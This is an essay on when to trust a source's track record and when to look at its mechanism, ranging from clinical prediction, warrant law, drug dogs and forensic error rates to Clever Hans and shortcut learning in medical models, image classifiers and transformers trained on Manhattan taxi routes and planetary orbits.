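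Feedback can also be clear but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check, then went on to the next patient without washing his hands. Many of them did develop typhoid, so his predictions would have scored well. His record was good evidence that the next patient he worried about would fall ill, but no evidence that he could recognise typhoid. Someone who watched him examine patients would have seen that he was spreading the infection himself.

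### A respectable method with a poor record

Clinical psychologists present the blindfolded man's problem in reverse. They train for years, meet their patients and discuss difficult cases with colleagues, which sounds like a good way to make predictions. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting things like whether students would do well or patients would become violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the judges had.

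Later reviews confirmed this on a larger scale, though the difference was usually modest. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Of the 136 studies they reviewed, 63 favoured the formula, 65 found no real difference, and 8 favoured the clinicians. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health, also found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate.

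An experiment by Lewis Goldberg (1970) helps explain why. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using profiles of 861 patients whose diagnoses were known. He worked out statistically how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test, and built a formula for each clinician using those weights. On new cases, the formula nearly always did better than the clinician it was based on. It had no extra information about the patients, but it treated the same evidence the same way every time, while people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

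If a formula has a better record than a clinician on the same kind of case, her training and care are poor reasons to prefer her prediction. Her confidence is also a poor reason. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidates.

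The formulas' record has limits too. Kahneman and Klein say that people should use a formula only if they have a body of similar cases and changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however often it has been right. Anyone who knows which facts go into the formula can see that it can't take account of a broken leg.

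### Ramanujan and the prime numbers

In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras who had no degree. It contained about 120 mathematical results, almost all without proof. Hardy later described how he judged them in *Ramanujan* (1940). Some were already known, and he could prove others, though with more trouble than he expected. A few were unlike anything he had seen, and he decided they must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. He also considered fraud, but thought great mathematicians were more common than frauds of such skill.

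After Ramanujan came to Cambridge in 1914, Hardy learned more about how he worked. In an obituary, Hardy wrote that Ramanujan had only a shadowy idea of what a proof was. He reached his results through argument, intuition and working from examples, and couldn't explain coherently how he did it. He also knew almost nothing about complex function theory, the study of functions of numbers that involve the square root of minus one, although much of his mathematics depended on it. Someone judging him by his method alone would have expected him to be wrong much of the time.

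Ramanujan told Hardy that he could calculate how many primes there are below any given number with negligible error, but he was mistaken. One of his formulas, which Bernhard Riemann had found before him, looks almost perfect at first. There are 664,579 primes below ten million, about as far as published tables went at the time, and the formula misses by only 88. But it misses by more than 1,800 below ten billion, and by more than 300,000 below ten million billion. These errors are still tiny fractions of the totals, but Ramanujan believed his approximations were much closer than they are.

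An exact formula for the number of primes up to a given number has a smooth main part and infinitely many wave-like corrections. The corrections come from the complex zeros of the zeta function, which are the points off the ordinary number line where the function equals zero. Hardy said that Ramanujan's theory of primes was what the theory would be if those zeros didn't exist. Ramanujan had found the main part but missed the corrections, which are small for small numbers and tend to grow as the numbers do. His success with the primes he could count was therefore weak evidence that his theory would hold for much larger ones, and someone who knew complex function theory could have explained why.

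The same ignorance mattered much less for Ramanujan's work on continued fractions and many other formulas, which he could test by calculating both sides to several decimal places. His notebooks contain more than 3,000 results, and the mathematician Bruce Berndt, who spent decades proving them, found very few serious errors. Ramanujan's inability to prove his results was therefore a poor reason to dismiss thousands of true theorems, though a reader who trusted him equally on everything would have been wrong about the primes.

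Hardy could avoid both mistakes because he knew which problems needed complex function theory. Someone without his training would have known only that a clerk with no degree was claiming remarkable things. This supports part of Levy's objection, since it took an expert to see where the gap in Ramanujan's method mattered. But a schoolteacher with a table of primes could have checked the formula up to ten million and found it very accurate.

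## Informants, detection dogs and machine evidence in court

An American judge may have only an hour to decide on a request for a search warrant, and the request often rests on the word of an informant whom the judge will never meet. The police need "probable cause" for the search, which means a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. So judges have had to decide how much weight to give an informant's record and how much to give the way he learned what he reports.

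### The two-part test

In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), two Houston officers had sworn, without giving details, that a credible person had given them reliable information about drugs in a house. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough for a warrant. The officers had to tell the magistrate deciding on the warrant some of the facts that led the informant to think the drugs were there (his "basis of knowledge"). They also had to give some reason to think him truthful or his information reliable (his "veracity"). These requirements are close to Fricker's competence and sincerity.

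The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Spinelli v. United States* (1969) shows how strict the test was. FBI agents followed William Spinelli for five days and saw him cross a bridge from Illinois to St. Louis on four of them. They also saw him park at an apartment house, where he used a flat with two telephones. An informant whom the FBI called reliable said Spinelli was taking illegal bets on those two lines. But the FBI didn't say why it thought the informant was reliable or how he knew about the betting, so the Court held that the magistrate couldn't tell whether the tip was more than casual rumour.

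A sufficiently detailed tip could pass without a stated basis of knowledge. The Court's model was *Draper v. United States* (1959), in which an informant told the police that a man would arrive by train with heroin on one of two mornings, and described his clothes, his bag and his fast walk. Someone who knows that much about another person's journey probably heard it from the traveller or from somebody close to him.

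### An overall judgement

On 3 May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter about a couple called Sue and Lance Gates. According to the letter, which is quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the couple sold drugs for a living, Sue was driving their car to Florida that day to have it loaded, and Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back. The police found that Lance did fly to Florida, spent the night in a motel room registered to his wife, and headed north by car with a woman the next morning. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

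The Illinois courts threw out the evidence because nobody knew who had written the letter or how the writer knew. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them and dropped the two-part test. It said that judges should consider all the circumstances together, and that strength in either veracity or basis of knowledge could make up for weakness in the other. For example, if an informant is known for unusually reliable predictions of certain crimes, his failure to explain how he knew about one of them shouldn't rule out that tip.

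When a good tip requires both honesty and knowledge, more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Suppose a magistrate is 95% sure that an informant is honest, but thinks there is only a 40% chance that he knows about the drugs rather than repeating a rumour. If these are independent, the chance that the tip rests on honest knowledge is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%. Complete certainty about his honesty would raise this only to 40%. The chance that the tip is true is somewhat higher, since some rumours are true.

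A record of correct tips can make up for the shortage because, like the blindfolded man's hundred descriptions, it is evidence of knowledge as well as honesty. The same is true of the details that the police independently confirmed in *Gates*. The Court stressed that the writer had predicted what the couple would do, which an outsider couldn't easily have guessed. Like the coin calls in Maher's example, the predictions were made before they were checked. Once confirmed, they amounted to a very short track record and also suggested that the writer had inside knowledge.

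The letter's writer had wrongly predicted that Sue would fly home after leaving the car. She drove back with her husband. Justice John Paul Stevens thought this mattered because the letter implied that one of them always stayed at home to guard the drugs. Many innocent people also fly to Florida and drive back on holiday. Rayner (1983), in *Illinois v Gates*, complained that the decision would let judges find probable cause on evidence they had previously thought inadequate.

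### Justice White's objection

Justice Byron White agreed that the warrant was valid, but he thought it passed the old test, so he saw no need to abandon that test. He noted that the U.S. Supreme Court had repeatedly refused to let the police search or arrest people on an officer's unsupported belief. In *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), a sheriff had sworn that two named men had committed a burglary, without saying why he thought so. The Court held that a magistrate needs enough information to make an independent judgement. White argued that if the unsupported word of an officer known to be honest isn't enough, an informant's can't be either.

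White's objection succeeds against a tip supported only by the informant's honesty, because an honest informant can be mistaken, just as an honest officer can. But an informant with a long record of correct tips has shown more than honesty. Suppose he has told the police 50 times that a particular house contained drugs, never explaining how he knew, and he was right 45 times. Laplace's rule gives his next tip a probability of about 88%, which is surely a fair probability. White wrote in *Spinelli* that an informant's past reliability couldn't establish probable cause for his current report any more than past experience with an officer could. As a claim about probability, this is wrong about both of them, since an officer whose unexplained hunches had been right 45 times out of 50 would also deserve to be believed.

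A better argument for White's conclusion is that more than probability is at stake. The Constitution gives the decision to a magistrate because the police have an interest in searching. A magistrate who approves a search because the officer is usually right has let the officer decide. She has hardly more control if the officer tells her that an unnamed informant is usually right, because she can't check the record herself. And the record she hears about is rarely as good as 45 out of 50. An affidavit may say only that the informant's tips have led to several arrests, which leaves out the tips that led to nothing. It may also leave out that he had bought drugs himself in the houses he reported earlier, but is now passing on something he heard in a bar.

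Some states, including Washington, Massachusetts and New York, have kept the two-part test under their own law. Vermont's highest court declined to follow *Illinois v. Gates* in 2012. Tennessee kept the test from 1989 until 2017. Courts in states that keep it will sometimes refuse a warrant on a tip that was probably right, but the test makes police ask informants how they know.

### The dog's record

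A drug-detection dog cannot explain how it detects drugs, so its handler can offer only evidence of how well it has performed. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court had to decide what kind of evidence that should be. Officer William Wheetley had stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired number plate, and Wheetley's dog, Aldo, signalled drugs at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found 200 loose pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. He stopped Harris again while Harris was on bail. Aldo signalled at the same door, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

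Florida's highest court had ruled that the state must produce the dog's field record, including its unconfirmed alerts, but the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan gave two reasons why field records mislead. If a dog misses drugs in a car, the police don't search it, so nobody discovers the mistake. And if the dog alerts but the police find nothing, it may still have been right, because the drugs were well hidden or had left a scent after being removed. The people running a controlled test know where the drugs are, so they can tell whether the dog is right. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such a test, a court may therefore presume that its alert gives probable cause, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary.

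Kagan is right that field records undercount a dog's misses, but Harris was complaining about an alert, not a miss. A driver whose car has been searched cares how often the police find something after an alert, and the field record measures that. The possibility that the dog smelled old traces of drugs doesn't fully answer Harris either. Such an alert may show that the dog's nose is working, but the officer wants to know whether there are drugs in the car now, or at least other evidence of a crime.

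Controlled tests can also overstate how reliable an alert is at the roadside, for the same reason that the criminal-face program would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a dog alerts to 95% of cars with drugs in them and 5% of cars without. Its alerts will be right 95% of the time in a test where half the cars contain drugs, but only about 28% of the time at a roadside where one car in fifty does. The police normally bring a dog to cars they already suspect, which makes its alerts more likely to be right, but a certificate can't show how much more likely. In 2011 the *Chicago Tribune* analysed three years of searches by suburban police and found that 44% of alerts had led officers to drugs or drug equipment, but only 27% had when the driver was Hispanic.

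A dog's handler may have such prejudices even though the dog can't know about them. Lisa Lit and colleagues (2011) tested 18 dogs and their handlers in a church that contained no drugs or explosives. The handlers believed that there were some, and that red paper marked the location in some rooms. They reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches, most often where the paper was. So a certification test should keep the handler from knowing where the drugs are, and should include places with none. The Court allowed for this problem to some extent. Kagan said that a defendant may raise questions about mechanism by arguing that the test was poor, that the handler cued the dog or that the dog was working in unfamiliar conditions.

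Florida's judges were therefore right to want the field record, but it would have been of little use in this case because Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to an arrest.

### Experts who can't spell out their method

Fingerprint examiners are a little like drug dogs. They judge whether the same finger made two prints, but they can't reduce that judgement to rules someone else could follow. In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists who advised Barack Obama, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a report on this and similar methods. The council said researchers should test methods that depend on human judgement by treating the examiner as a black box. They should give many examiners many pairs of samples, some from the same source and some not, and count the mistakes. The council wouldn't accept experience,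 training or professional certificates as a substitute.

The 2016 report "Forensic Science in Criminal Courts" found fingerprint comparison scientifically valid, but with a higher error rate than jurors probably expect. In an FBI study, examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 1 in 600. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 306. A study in Miami found a rate of about 1 in 24, though many of those mistakes may have been clerical.

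Firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge, did not pass. The advisers found only one well-designed study, with about 1 false match in 66, and wanted at least one more from a different group. Keith Monson and colleagues (2023) have since published a larger study, with false-match rates below 1%. For bite marks, the advisers found no good evidence that examiners could identify anyone reliably.

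Prosecutors objected strongly, and the Attorney General, Loretta Lynch, declined to adopt the recommendations. Some critics said the advisers had ignored a large body of research. The advisers invited them to send in the missing research, and reported in January 2017 that it hadn't changed their main conclusions. In 2021 the Justice Department published a longer reply, arguing that no single type of study is the only way to validate a method, and that error rates from such studies don't transfer straightforwardly to real cases.

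The Justice Department is right that a rate averaged over many volunteers may not apply to the examiner in the witness box, who may be better or worse. Smudged prints are also a different task from easy ones. This is the reference-class problem again. But without any measured rate, a juror has only the examiner's own confidence to go on. The average is therefore still worth having, and its uncertainty is a good reason to also test the particular examiner on prints like the one in the case.

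Other critics think the measured error rates are too low. In the firearms study that the advisers accepted, examiners answered "inconclusive" in about a third of the comparisons of cartridges from different guns, and the error rate of 1 in 66 excludes those answers. An examiner who knows he is being tested can avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive" when a comparison is hard. If he is less cautious when a detective is waiting for a result, he will make more mistakes at work than in the study.

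### Machines without a witness

Expert testimony in a federal court must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have also considered a method's known error rate. But a police officer who ran a face-recognition program without knowing how it works could present its match in court, and Rule 702 might not apply because he isn't giving an expert opinion.

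The judges and lawyers on the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

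The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, many of which questioned whether courts needed the rule (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes a 13-page letter in which the Justice Department made a similar argument. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts,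 especially in criminal cases.

Others accepted the rule's aim but objected to its wording. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, warned that "machine-generated" could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. This could happen if lawyers read a rule about evidence offered without an expert as permission to leave the expert out. A witness at the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) wanted the committee to write standards for machines instead of borrowing wording meant for human experts.

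The main substantive dispute was whether a party should always need an expert to show that a system is reliable, or whether unbiased validation tests could be enough. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the rule as a compromise. The rule now covered "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to notify the other side.

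In its explanatory note, the committee wrote that if nobody can explain a system's results, a court should usually find that the party hasn't shown the system to be reliable. The party may still succeed if an expert describes how the system was trained, and validation studies or similar evidence show a low error rate. So a strong enough record can make up for an unknown mechanism, much as it can for an informant under *Gates*. The committee also told judges to ask whether the system was tested in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. A face-recognition program that does well on passport photographs may do badly on a dark, blurred picture from a car park.

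Inexplicable systems are the usual case in modern machine learning, since nobody writes out the steps by which a trained network reaches its answers, but the committee's note treats them as arising only "sometimes". Judges who followed the note would therefore start by doubting most of the systems the rule was meant for, and their decisions would depend almost entirely on the validation studies. Courts treat drug dogs less strictly, although nobody can explain how their noses work either. The stricter treatment of programs is justified because a program's mistake at trial could send someone to prison, while a dog's mistake usually leads to a driver being searched, and because a defence lawyer can't cross-examine a program.

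The committee decided to hear from technical experts before sending the new draft out for comment, and they met in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 was still a draft at that point, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

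## Sources that are right because of a proxy

Drug dogs can appear to find drugs wherever their handlers expect them. Hans, a horse in Berlin, was a similar case. He became famous a century ago for tapping with his right forefoot to answer questions from his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. He seemed able to add, read German, tell the time and name the notes in a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

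People who suspected a trick couldn't find one, including a professional trainer who spent a long time looking for signals before giving up. Hans also answered some other questioners, who had no obvious reason to help him cheat. Others suggested that Hans was using his sense of smell or picking up rays from the human brain.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he settled the question by testing the horse when nobody present knew the answer. When he showed Hans number cards that no person could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men repeated the tests knowing the answers. Pfungst alternated the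 two kinds of test to rule out fatigue as the cause of the failures.

Hans's admirers already had an explanation for such failures. They said that he could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, and that he lost respect for him. This fits the results as well as the theory that Hans was taking cues, so Pfungst needed a test on which the two theories disagreed. He put large blinders on the horse and had the questioner, who knew the answer, stand where Hans could hear him but not see him. Hans now had no reason to lose respect, but he was right in only 6% of 35 tests. When he could see the questioner, he was right in 89% of 56 tests. (Popular accounts often give these two percentages as the results for questioners who did and didn't know the answer.)

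An earlier version of this test had nearly given the wrong result. Von Osten had supplied smaller blinders, and Hans kept straining to see around them. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether he had succeeded, and he answered correctly in 72% of those. Von Osten counted doubtful cases like these as ones in which Hans couldn't see, which made it look as if the horse could answer without seeing anybody.

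Pfungst eventually spotted the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, a questioner would bend forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans would start tapping. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner would jerk his head up slightly without realising it, and Hans would stop. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap. Hans answered 14, whereas a horse that could add but disliked ignorant people would have stopped at seven. About 25 other tests like this had similar results.

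Hans's record was genuine, and anyone who kept questioning him in the usual way would have kept getting right answers. But he was relying on a proxy, the questioner's head movement, which goes with the right answer only if the questioner knows it. Hans was therefore reliable only when the questioner didn't need his answer. The mechanism also explains some smaller failures. His answers got worse towards evening, as the light faded, and they were never right when the questioner stood more than four and a half metres away.

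### Asthma and pneumonia

Pfungst could make Hans fail as often as he liked because the failures harmed only von Osten. Doctors can't test a program that way if its mistakes would kill people.

In the mid-1990s, a group of American researchers compared several machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, as about one in ten did. A hospital would admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. In the talk *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017), one of the researchers, recalls that neural networks were the most accurate method, but that the group decided they weren't safe to use on patients. It chose logistic regression instead, which gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the weights.

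This meant giving up a good deal of accuracy. Verma and Gill (2021), two students who summarised the research for a course, compare the two methods by AUC, the measure Wu and Zhang used for their criminal-face program. The neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

A third method, which learned rules that people could read, gave the reason for rejecting the networks. Trained on the same data, it learned the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, although any doctor would expect the opposite, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to Caruana, doctors considered these patients very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. People with asthma also tend to go to a doctor sooner. Their treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

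Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with the usual intensive treatment, but 20% would die if the hospital sent them home. (These figures are invented.) A program that gives them a 5% risk is right about the asthma patients in the hospital's files. But if the hospital sends asthma patients home because their predicted risk is low, 20% of them will die. Using the low death rate as a proxy for safety at home takes away the treatment that keeps the rate low.

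More tests on old records would not have revealed this, because the hospital had treated its asthma patients intensively and its files couldn't show what happened to similar patients who stayed at home. Likewise, the art dealer learned nothing about how Nora judged reframed paintings from a thousand more in their original frames.

The evidence about the mechanism was indirect. Nobody had found the asthma rule inside a neural network, but the researchers inferred that the networks had probably learned it because a simpler method had found it in the same data. Logistic regression had learned it too, but the researchers could see its weight for asthma and change it. They had no such simple way to correct a network, and they also had to worry about similar patterns that nobody had noticed yet.

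That worry turned out to be justified. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of another talk, reports that a newer kind of readable model later found the same pattern for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. The researchers hadn't realised until then that asthma wasn't the only problem. If they had corrected the asthma rule in a neural network and then used the network, it might still have sent heart patients home.

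We can't say how many patients the decision saved, because no hospital used the networks. Logistic regression would have made more mistakes about other patients, and some of those could have been fatal too. But the network's better score came from patients whom doctors had already treated, so it was weak evidence that the network would decide better whom to treat.

Hospitals may now face this choice less often. The newer models fit a separate curve for each fact, such as the patient's age, and add up the results, so a doctor can inspect and correct each curve. According to the abstract, these models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems. If so, London's premise that the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain holds less often in medicine than he thought.

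Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the uncorrected model, with its asthma rule intact, is a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, and asthma patients who get that care die less often. The same model can therefore be reliable for an insurer but dangerous for a doctor deciding whom to admit.

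### Wolves in the snow

The pneumonia researchers were specialists who knew that asthma is dangerous. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether seeing what a program relies on would change other people's minds. They deliberately trained a bad program to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The program learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture.

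They then showed ten of the program's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. In the other two, the program called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten students said they trusted the program to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using.

Next, the researchers showed the students the same ten photographs, highlighting the parts that had most influenced each answer. They had found these parts by hiding patches of each photograph in many combinations and recording how the program's answer changed. The highlighted parts were mostly snow. Only three students now trusted the program, and 25 mentioned snow.

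The evidence about the mechanism clearly helped, but anyone who looked at which answers were wrong could already have told from the record that the program relied on snow. A program that relies on snow should fail on exactly the two photographs this one got wrong. The score of eight out of ten would not have shown this by itself. The students also had no reason to doubt the highlighting, and the researchers knew it was right because they had planted the fault themselves. Someone who uses the same technique on an ordinary program doesn't know in advance what the highlighting should show.

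Researchers have since found similar faults in programs that nobody deliberately made faulty. Bachmann and Nagarajan named one of these the "Clever Hans cheat" in 2024 because it resembles the horse's trick. In their task, several paths lead out from a central point, and every stop is numbered. A language model gets a list of which stops are connected and has to write out the route from the centre to the end of one particular path. The only hard part is choosing the right path at the start.

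During training, the model predicts each stop after seeing the correct route up to that point. After the first step, it can therefore find the next stop by looking up what is connected to the last one. It will be right nearly every time without learning to plan, because the route it sees already includes the hard choice, the first step, much as the questioner had already done Hans's sums. When it has to write the whole route alone, it can only guess the first step, so with seven paths it will be right about one time in seven.

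This fault comes from the training method, so a different method can remove it. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to also predict its own next internal state. The model solved nearly all of these puzzles, including those with seven paths.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Proxies such as snow or a nodding head are easy to describe once found, but it is harder to say what a large model relies on when its answers depend on thousands of facts at once. Two groups of researchers who studied one such model came to different conclusions about what it relied on.

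In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey had a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-east, east". The models were given no map and learned only to predict the next turn. Some trained on the shortest routes, and others on random walks to the destination.

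Almost every turn the models predicted was legal, meaning that a street led that way. When they planned routes between pairs of places that weren't in their training data, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid from start to finish. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Judged only by this record, the models seemed to have learned the street map, with its 4,580 intersections, just from the directions.

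But a program can make legal moves without using any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds a thousand discs. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full.

They therefore used harder tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, they should allow the same onward journeys. The model trained on random walks met this condition only about half the time, and the others 10% of the time or less.

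They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They used real streets wherever they could and invented a new one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Random errors couldn't explain this, because when the researchers added mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, the map came out much closer to Manhattan.

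Next they introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. In one version they picked the new turn at random, and in the other they used the legal turn the model gave the lowest probability. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
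|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes, random detours | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on shortest routes, least likely turns | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random walks, random detours | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Trained on random walks, least likely turns | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. If 1% of turns are detours, about a third of such routes will contain at least one, and about a third of that model's routes failed. So a single detour seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes that contained one. The model had been trained only on the best possible routes and had not learned how to recover after leaving one.

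The random-walk model was far more robust, but it also failed often when detours were very frequent. Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the models had recovered the map, and that this was why they couldn't cope with detours.

### What was inside the taxi model

That conclusion was about the mechanism, but most of the evidence for it came from the models' answers. The strange map, for example, was drawn from the routes the model produced, and nobody had found it inside the model. A driver with a perfect map who keeps losing his place would also try to take turns that don't exist, and a map reconstructed from his journeys would be nonsense.

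Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model trained on random walks and found that it was like this driver. They averaged its internal activity over many journeys to find the pattern that went with each intersection. They could then tell where the taxi was from the activity alone, and for 99.6% of intersections they were right at least 90% of the time on new journeys.

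Finding a pattern doesn't show that the model uses it, so the researchers also tried changing it. They took a taxi one turn from its destination and replaced the pattern for its actual intersection with the pattern for another, also one turn from the destination but in a different direction. If the model relied on these patterns, it should now choose the turn that would be right from the substituted intersection. It did so in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the researchers put in the pattern for a random intersection and 0% when they changed nothing.

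The model had also learned the streets. From its activity at one intersection, the researchers could predict which intersection a given turn would lead to with 89% accuracy. They also found an internal signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant places.

The model sometimes made illegal turns because the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of its internal activity, so they overlap. Normally the pattern for the true position is by far the strongest. When it weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model chooses a turn that would be legal there. That turn is usually legal at the true position too, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. The model also keeps track of its last few positions, which helps it recover.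 But if the pattern for the true position gets weak enough, the model picks a street that doesn't exist.

The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary training journeys met both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the journeys used to produce the strange map. Detours cause trouble for the same reason. Beckmann and colleagues found that a forced turn disrupted the model no more than any other turn. But the legal turn the model rates least likely nearly always leads away from the destination, so after many such turns the taxi has travelled a long way and still has far to go.

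They also re-examined the test in which two routes meet at the same intersection. In all 146 pairs they checked, the model had correctly identified the shared intersection at the end of both routes. In the 94 of these pairs that failed the test, the model made its errors on the journey onward from that intersection.

As a further check, they strengthened the signal for the true position after every turn. In their version of the detour test, the share of successful journeys rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the journeys still failed, so a weak signal at the point where they boosted it can't explain all the failures.

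The original diagnosis still looks right for the other models. The same method could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in a model trained on shortest routes, and 17% in one trained on slightly varied shortest routes. It may have missed a map stored in some other form, but those models also failed almost every journey in the detour test.

Both diagnoses imply that the random-walk model will do worse in conditions unlike its training. Someone who had read only the first study and decided not to rely on the model for journeys full of detours would have been right, but for the wrong reason. The second diagnosis is more useful because it identifies which journeys to avoid. You could trust the model with a detour or two on a short trip, but stop trusting it if it is still far from its destination after 60 turns. The diagnosis also suggests training the model on more journeys like that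 to fix the problem.

More training seems to help. The random-walk model had gone through its training data only once, and 74% of its routes were valid when random turns replaced three-quarters of its choices. Teoh and colleagues trained models on the same data six times over. With the same share of random turns, 85% of an ordinary model's routes were valid, and this rose to 95% with other training methods. The models and test journeys also differed from the earlier ones, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to extra training.

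### Predicting orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This let him predict where a planet would be, but it didn't explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

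Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer would make the same step. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets at regular intervals and asking for the next ones. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions follow the true values, and 1 is a perfect score.)

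They then trained it further, on a small number of correct examples, to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's law should do this well, since the force follows directly from the masses and the distance. Its predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best fit its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different one each time. One depended only on the mass of one of the bodies. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

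This is weaker evidence than finding a wrong law inside the model, because the researchers inferred what it had learned from its behavior on a new task after more training. But it shows that the model's almost perfect record at predicting orbits was no guide to how well it would predict forces. It is not a reason to distrust the model about orbits like those it trained on.

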